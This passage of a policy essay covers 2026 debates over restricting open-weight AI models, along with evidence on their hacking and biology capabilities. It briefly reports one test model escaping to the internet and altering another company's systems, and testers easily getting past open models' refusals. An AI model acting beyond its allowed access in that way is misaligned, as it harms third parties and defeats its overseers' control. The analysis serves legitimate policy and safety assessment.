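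*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) uses two Meta models to criticise the exemption. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, a testing firm's mistake let the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt the successor from the testing on the grounds that anyone will be able to download it.

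The NSA's test measures what a model can do in cyberspace, so it is useful even for open models, whose safeguards users can remove. If a model can break into a well-defended network, that is worth knowing whether or not it has been trained to refuse, and the finding would be more useful before publication than after. This is a better answer to the common objection that removable safeguards make testing open models pointless than MacCarthy's reply that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That reply is true but understates the difference, since the provider of a closed model can still step in.

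A stronger defence of the exemption is that open models have lagged behind closed ones, so testing the leading closed models may already show the government what open models will later be able to do. That warning may be short, however. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If an open model took the lead, testing closed models would give no warning of its capabilities.

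Companies are also under pressure to take part in the voluntary review. MacCarthy points out that a company that refuses has to worry about export controls or some other intervention. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing AI models, but this limits only what officials can do under that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic's hosted models ten days after Trump signed the order.

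### Repeated attempts to restrict Chinese models

American open models escaped review, but parts of the administration kept trying to restrict Chinese ones. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models, based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes these drafts and three other plans from the same year, and reports that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. The account relies on anonymous sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to it.

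The idea came back in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at a far lower price than comparable American models. By then some of the officials who had blocked the earlier plans, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and those more concerned about national security had gained influence. The White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce spent weeks debating how far to intervene, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. They backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected.

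The table sets out the main proposals. None had become law or policy by mid-October 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce supply-chain rules | Restrict Chinese open-source models | Officials halted the draft, which dates from summer 2025 |
| Security advisory from the NSA and the White House cyber office | Warn American firms about Chinese laboratories | Officials halted it in 2025 |
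| Executive order on hosting | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Officials halted it in 2025 |
| Entity List designation | Require licences for exports to named Chinese laboratories | Officials halted it in 2025 and threatened it again in July 2026 |
| Ban on cloud business | Stop American cloud companies from dealing with Chinese developers of open models | Officials discussed it in summer 2026 and backed off |
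| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Two House members introduced it on October 1, 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from using listed companies' models and their derivatives | It was part of a pending bill in October 2026 |

The administration publicly distinguishes releasing models openly from alleged theft. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, but praised legitimate distillation as part of open innovation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that engaged in such secret distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Under this position, the government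 could punish one Chinese developer for how it trained a model without punishing another that published an equally powerful one.

Domestic competition also shapes the debate. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that these laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese models. OpenAI later signed an industry letter against regulating open weights, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The companies have an obvious commercial interest either way, but that interest is not evidence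 of whether a particular model is dangerous.

Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that in late August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models, and that a separate draft order for a public-private body to supervise model releases had stalled. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by October 15 the government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on the Entity List for distillation. Sacks had by then suggested that the government would have less reason to step in if American companies blocked distillation themselves.

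### Sorting models by country of origin

The two bills in Congress would still let private companies download Chinese weights, but could affect many of those companies. Under the China FIREWALL Act, agencies would have to remove covered AI applications from their systems and could not buy software that relies on a restricted model, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American firm that built its accounting software on Qwen could no longer sell it to the federal government. The firm might then switch models for all its customers, since maintaining two versions is expensive.

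Section 1651 names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Huawei. It would also cover derivative models, meaning those whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted system. A developer can create a derivative by fine-tuning a restricted model, distilling it, merging it with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Without this clause, a supplier could sell a renamed Chinese model as its own.

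The clause would be hard to apply, though. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen has nearly the same structure and weights as the original, so an investigator who has both sets of files can usually tell that they are related. Distillation leaves much weaker traces, because the new model has its own weights. A supplier may not know that its training data contained text written by a Chinese model. The Pentagon would also have to define "substantially".

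Rules based on origin are a poor substitute for release tiers if the aim is to limit dangerous abilities. They would bar a weak model from Xiaomi, another of the ten companies, but allow a much stronger one from France. They make more sense as protection for the buyer, since an agency may fear that a Chinese developer has hidden a backdoor in a model or could be pressed by its government to do so. Those fears don't extend to what other people do with the same weights. A procurement rule may well be sensible for agencies that hold sensitive data, but it does not reduce the number of people who have the weights.

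A milder option is to warn companies about a model's origin. The security advisory that officials abandoned in 2025 would have told companies where a model came from and why that might matter, while leaving the choice to them. In 2026 a person familiar with government discussions told Axios of a similar push to publicise possible backdoors and weak security in Chinese models. Another expected procurement rules, threats and public pressure to be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

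Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that the government make every model's access to the American market depend on safety tests, whether the model is open or closed and regardless of where it was made. That would be closer to a tiered scheme, because a model's abilities would determine its treatment. It would also demand far more of American developers than anything the administration has adopted.

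### Backing American alternatives

The administration has also tried to help American developers compete with Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the United States to have leading open models, and by the summer of 2026 some officials preferred building up American open models to restricting foreign ones. The Energy Department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote the American models. The exemption from the August review fits the same policy, since it spares American open-weight developers the paperwork.

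One argument for this support, made by Hedlin, is that if America gave up on open weights, Chinese models would keep spreading abroad and the United States would have less influence over how safe they were. American developers could publish models with better safeguards, and the government would have more credibility in proposing shared safety standards to China if the United States had comparable models of its own to restrain. The argument depends on the hope that developers will find ways to remove dangerous abilities or add safeguards that users cannot easily strip out.

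Funding is a more immediate problem, because a developer that gives away its weights has less to sell. Hedlin proposes that the government promise to pay for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The payments would let officials reward safe releases without forbidding any. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, has invested about $800 million in the start-up Reflection AI, according to Zhou. In October 2026 Reflection published its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters.

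Promoting open models can conflict with restricting them. If BIS required a licence for powerful open models, it would slow the developers that the Energy Department wants to help. A rule covering only Chinese models would avoid that conflict, but American companies that build on those models would lose access to them and have few equally good American replacements.

### What existing law could reach

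The law treats weights leaving the United States differently from weights arriving from China. The main obstacle to restricting exports of American weights is that export controls exclude published technology. This exclusion comes from Commerce Department regulations, so the department could narrow it, as it has for some encryption software and for files used to make guns on 3D printers. A new rule could likewise keep certain weights subject to export controls even after publication, but it would face a constitutional challenge from people who regard publishing weights as speech.

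According to Lawfare, the United States had used export controls on chips before, but never on an AI model until the June order to Anthropic. Lawyers disagree about the order because Anthropic was hosting the models and not sending anyone the weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review compares the laws that might support such an order and finds that none squarely does. When a developer publishes weights, people abroad who download them plainly do receive them, but in 2025 BIS accepted that developers could publish weights without a licence. It is untested whether BIS could use a letter like the one Anthropic received to stop a developer from uploading a model's weights for the first time.

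Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List would not in itself forbid Americans to use its models' weights. The list restricts what people send to a named company, and an American who downloads Kimi K3 sends its developer, Moonshot, nothing of substance. Axios writes that listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That may happen in practice, since cautious companies tend to avoid listed firms altogether.

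The supply-chain power fits better. Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Department block Americans from acquiring or using technology from foreign adversaries when doing so poses an undue risk. The department used this power in 2024 to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The same power was probably the basis for the halted draft on Chinese models. Lawyers would still have to show that a foreign company has some interest in the transaction, which is less obvious when a user downloads a copy that someone else has shared under a licence that lets anyone redistribute the model.

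Sanctions would go further, since they can forbid almost all dealings with a named company. The Treasury imposes them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA bars the president from regulating the import or export of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal courts relied partly on that limit to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using Chinese weights could argue that they are informational materials too. The government could reply that weights function like a machine and don't convey information to a reader. The same argument would arise under the 2019 supply-chain order, which also relies on IEEPA.

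Existing powers are most useful against companies that handle the weights for others. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if the government picks the right chokepoints, and MacCarthy points out that a ban could cover hosting sites and cloud providers. Either would be much harder to enforce against a researcher with a copy on a private computer.

California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). California's law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new one, and making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment. Developers who openly release such a model must therefore publish a report, but they do not need the state's approval. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress circulated draft legislation that would temporarily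 override some state AI laws.

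## How much danger do public weights add?

The security argument for restricting published weights has four steps:

1. A capable model can help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor all the copies or withdraw them.
4. Publishing the weights gives attackers help that they could not already get.

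Few people dispute that published weights cannot be recalled. The other steps in the argument need evidence, and there is more of it for hacking than for biology because testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network.

### What open models can do to a network

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), came out four days before Moonshot published the weights. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into an exploit, or working attack. The model earns credit for milestones along the way, the last and most serious of which is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as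 Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it for 20 on average.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

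The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gets it into the network first. They could not conclude much about well-defended companies, because The Last Ones has no defenders, contains a deliberate route through the network and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The assessment was also preliminary, and its overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability was based on ExploitBench alone.

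Stronger open models soon followed. On August 14 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Zhipu considered the model risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the paper calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

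In December AISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, against Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the United States had put under export control in June. Kimi completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be luck, but the two models were clearly at a similar level. The networks again had no human defenders.

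By October 6, more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own machines.

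### Refusals and missing abilities

A developer can try to make a published model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by keeping it from learning dangerous skills.

Refusals have provided little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack that the British and American institutes tested, despite its safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

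These testers did not need to train the refusals away, though AISI says doing so is often easy. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu had also given GLM-5.3 systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Downloaders do not have to run these systems, so for them the two-week delay could improve only what Zhipu trained into the model.

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Yet the model matched Mythos 5 in December and refused none of AISI's tasks. It might have scored even higher without the reduction. But hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. It would be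 hard to make a model this good at repairing software without also making it good at finding flaws.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also illustrates a problem with testing a model only in the form its developer publishes. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, with much more computing power than it had previously used for that stage of training. Kimi K3's weights had been public since July, so in principle somebody else could have done the same, though few outsiders have Moonshot's skill or hardware. The July assessment described what Kimi K3 could do that month, but further training turned the same weights into a considerably more dangerous model.

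### The evidence from biology

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous downloaders could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking, as a well-resourced attacker might. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open models, but it did not advance them substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

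This is a better test than asking a model dangerous questions and counting the refusals, because it assumes that attackers will remove the refusals. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and its evaluations could not show how much the model would help someone in a real laboratory. OpenAI also had to test with the training methods of 2025, and attackers can use better ones on the same weights years later.

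AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models outperform PhD-level experts on written tests of answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for tasks modelled on work with viruses.

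The models made no statistically significant difference. About 5% of the novices who had them completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences weren't significant either. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

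The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but about little else. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect a modest effect. The trial did not test trained biologists, who might benefit more from a model because they can already do the manual work. The best downloadable models are also now more capable than those in the trial. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

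Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data may, however, be a more durable safeguard than refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered this way. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with earlier kinds of safeguard.

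A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for example through a search tool, so filtering helps least against people who know what to look for. The models in the study had 6.9 billion weights, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot fix models that are already public. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because a developer can leave specialised virology out of the training data much more easily than programming.

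### How long open models take to catch up

The fourth step of the argument depends on what attackers can already get, so it matters how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the best-known estimate. AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, found pairs with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

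AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from some that a technically minded beginner could do to eight that usually need ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The gap was wider on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

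AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The network results are also harder to interpret, since a model that stalls halfway through may be bad at hacking or just bad at keeping a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. Still, other estimates are similar. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 is comparable to the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

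In July AISI could not say whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made that spring. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from general sale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Open models have since reached most of the milestones of that period.

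| Milestone | Closed model | Open-weight model | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores on AISI's 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Under 4 months, but much less reliable than the best closed models |
| Building exploits about as often as Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, around the end of August 2026 | Nearly 5 months |
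| Similar results on AISI's newer networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months |
| Completing Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December 2026 | None so far | Unknown |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held". *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have beaten the next test, Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not complete it. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

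A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind, about a third as long. Even if open models stay five months behind, the models anyone can download become more dangerous as quickly as closed models improve.

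### The same release in two situations

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. It depends on timing as well as on the model. For example, an imaginary developer called Alder wants to publish its frontier model. Attackers who have only older tools carry out 10 serious break-ins a month. With a model as good as Alder's, they would carry out 14.

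If another company has already published an equally good model, attackers will carry out 14 break-ins a month whether or not Alder releases its own, so refusing Alder permission would prevent none of them. If no equal model is public, Alder's release adds four break-ins a month until somebody else publishes one. If that takes five months, the marginal risk of Alder's release is 20 break-ins.

Alder's model has the same weights, safeguards and test scores in both cases, so an official who looked only at the model would miss the most important fact about its release.

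Real cases are more complicated, partly because equally capable models can differ greatly in price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheaper model lets an attacker try many more targets, so it can add risk even if it has no new capabilities.

It is also unclear how much help attackers can already get from closed models. The British and American institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open model than from a closed one that scores much higher. Closed models reduce the marginal risk of an open release only to the extent that attackers can bypass their safeguards without losing their accounts.

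DeepSeek's policy for its lowest tier relies on marginal risk: it lets the company publish a model when stronger open weights exist. The reasoning is sound for each such model, but it can't justify a release by the first developer to reach a new level. AISI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model at its level, so Moonshot could not say that an equal one was already public. A government using marginal risk would have to focus on the few releases a year that set a new record and allow most of the others.

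### Defenders and hardware

Supporters of open release reply, with good reason, that defenders can use the same models. The hosting company Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models during a test in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Zhipu made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced tools and should not depend on a few closed-model companies for them, according to Baptista and Chen.

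But publication gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, and defenders have more to do. Once a model has found a flaw, somebody must write a fix and every affected organisation must install it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed it. For this reason, Chmura expected more attacks on flaws that were known but not yet fixed.

Defenders therefore benefit most when they get a model first. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had almost five months before everyone could download the weights of a comparable model, GLM-5.3. Zhipu also gave selected partners early access, but planned to hold the weights back for only two weeks. A head start probably helps less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer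 than sending out a software update.

Another reply is that the most capable open models are too large for most people to run. Even heavily compressed, at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. The millions of dollars in hardware costs that Webster mentions are a real obstacle for someone who wants to own the machines.

Hardware is much less of an obstacle for someone who can rent it. AISI put the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. A company that rents out the model might be able to stop misuse, but governments and large criminal groups can afford to run a model privately. The need for hardware also doesn't prevent harms that require only a small model, such as making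 sexual images of children.

### What a ban could buy

The security argument for restricting weights is strongest for hacking. Open models can now carry out whole attacks on weakly defended networks, their refusals barely slow a tester down, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. But most of the added danger comes from the first release at each new level of capability, and until now another release has usually matched it within months. The potential harm is greater in biology, but the evidence that models help is much weaker. The only large laboratory trial found no significant effect, though it used models that are now well out of date.

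How long a ban could delay attackers depends on who obeys it. An American ban on publishing weights would have delayed hackers very little in 2026, because the most capable open models came from China. A Chinese ban would have kept GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro off the internet, and attackers would have had to wait for a developer elsewhere to publish something as good. Nobody has measured how long that would have taken. If every country with a leading developer took part, the wait could be much longer, and it might end with a theft or leak instead of a release.

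The delay is most useful if defenders use the stronger model in the meantime, as they did under Project Glasswing. Without such a programme, a ban would mainly postpone the same attacks. A permanent ban on one model also makes little sense on these grounds. In the example above, refusing Alder prevents 20 break-ins over five months and none after that, so a five-month delay would protect people just as well.

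## What would restrictions cost innovation, competition and other countries?

Any rule that keeps weights from attackers also keeps them from hospitals, start-ups and foreign governments. How much these users lose depends on whether an API would serve them as well and, if not, whether they need the newest model.

### What an API cannot replace

Privacy is one reason to run an open model on one's own computers. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has made this point, according to Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that Airbnb used an open model from Alibaba for customer service. Many providers of closed models promise by contract not to keep customers' data, which is probably enough for most businesses. That doesn't help a site without an internet connection, or an office whose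 rules forbid sending documents out. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind the best models, but the canton's version translates these documents better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

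Fine-tuning also lets people adapt a model to languages and tasks that its developer neglected. Singapore's national AI programme makes a model for Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other Southeast Asian languages. The programme used to build on Llama, but in late 2025 it switched to a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights. The resulting model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to China Economic Net's *The Real Export in China's AI Boom Is the Foundation* (2026). Some closed providers also sell limited fine-tuning, but the customer can't take the finished model elsewhere.

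Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works. With the weights on their own machines, they can record the numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes. An API usually returns only the answer. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) add in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that researchers with the weights can combine models and develop cheaper ways to run them. However, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* points out that outsiders would also need the training data to reproduce or challenge developers' work.

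A customer who holds the weights is also safe from a sudden cutoff like the one Anthropic's customers faced in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes American export control policy as erratic, with officials deciding about access to advanced models "on the fly", and says this makes American AI harder to sell abroad.

This independence is only partial, because running a model requires hardware. Lawfare compares Chinese open weights to the subsidised equipment China used to enter foreign telecom markets. The weights cost almost nothing, but they are useless without other, far more expensive components. Developers can also tighten the licence on their next model. Chinese licences grew more generous up to 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In November 2026, however, the House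 Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### What the adoption figures leave out

Nobody knows how much people use open weights, so the published figures are all proxies, such as download counts. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that collects figures from elsewhere, puts Chinese models at 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in November 2025 and American ones at 15.8%. The other two-thirds or so were of models attributed to neither country. Downloads are also a poor guide to use, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated testing system may download the same files every night.

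According to Luong, who counted more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives, Qwen was the largest family of related models in March 2026. A derivative may be a national language model or a student's experiment that nobody else has opened. Some are merely compressed copies of another model.

Closed models account for 80% of tokens processed and 95% of revenue, according to Longterm Wiki. The site gives these figures second-hand, so they are rough orders of magnitude at best. Both probably understate how much people use open models, because outsiders can't count the tokens a company processes on its own machines, and a company that downloads a model for free adds nothing to model revenue, however heavily it relies on the model.

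The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American use of Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and reportedly built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. They concluded that Chinese open weights are already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that firms choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable as the best available. A government that restricted these models would therefore learn about some of the affected firms only when they complained.

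### Companies take sides

On July 24, 2026, while the White House was debating what to do about Kimi K3, 25 companies and other organisations signed an open letter that Nvidia had put together, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks them not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation. The first signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

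The letter never mentions China, although Chinese models had set off the debate. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it rejects prohibition as the remedy. The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, and the letter does not rule out registration, so a company could sign it and still support a tiered scheme with light requirements for most models.

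OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), an article for the technology blog Techdirt, reports that they joined within days, after coverage had focused on their absence. The August version of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 signers, including Amazon, SpaceX, DoorDash and Lambert's newsletter.

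Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the support was genuine. Many signers had something to gain. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft earn money when people run open models, and DoorDash had to answer the committees' questions about Chinese models. Signing did not change how OpenAI and Google release models, since they keep their best models closed and publish smaller ones.

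Anthropic did not sign. In a separate statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries most that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than America's, which it could do without publishing anything. He also worries about misuse and accepts that open weights may carry a higher risk. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He asks instead for tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

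Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputes its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wants testing to settle both questions.

Amodei's testing rule would create a release tier, since it would exempt less capable models. He doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails. A developer could add filters to a closed model and try again, but it doesn't have that option with an open model and might have to keep the weights private. Amodei mentions research on new training methods that may make open models safer, but until they work, the same test could stop many more open releases than closed ones.

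In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "Everything That Makes Them Good", and he notes that the company has never released an open-weight model. He regards distillation as learning, not theft. He expects an open model to become a foundation for the next generation of software, as Linux did for the internet, and he thinks restrictions would guarantee that this foundation is made outside America.

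The headline goes too far, because a safety test is not a ban, but Masnick has a point about the effect. The most capable open models are Chinese, and Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If the chip controls and the crackdown worked as he hopes, open models would stay legal but fall further behind, and some of their users would become Anthropic's customers. Amodei's security argument could still be right, but users would have weaker open models than they would have had otherwise.

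### Do restrictions favour closed models?

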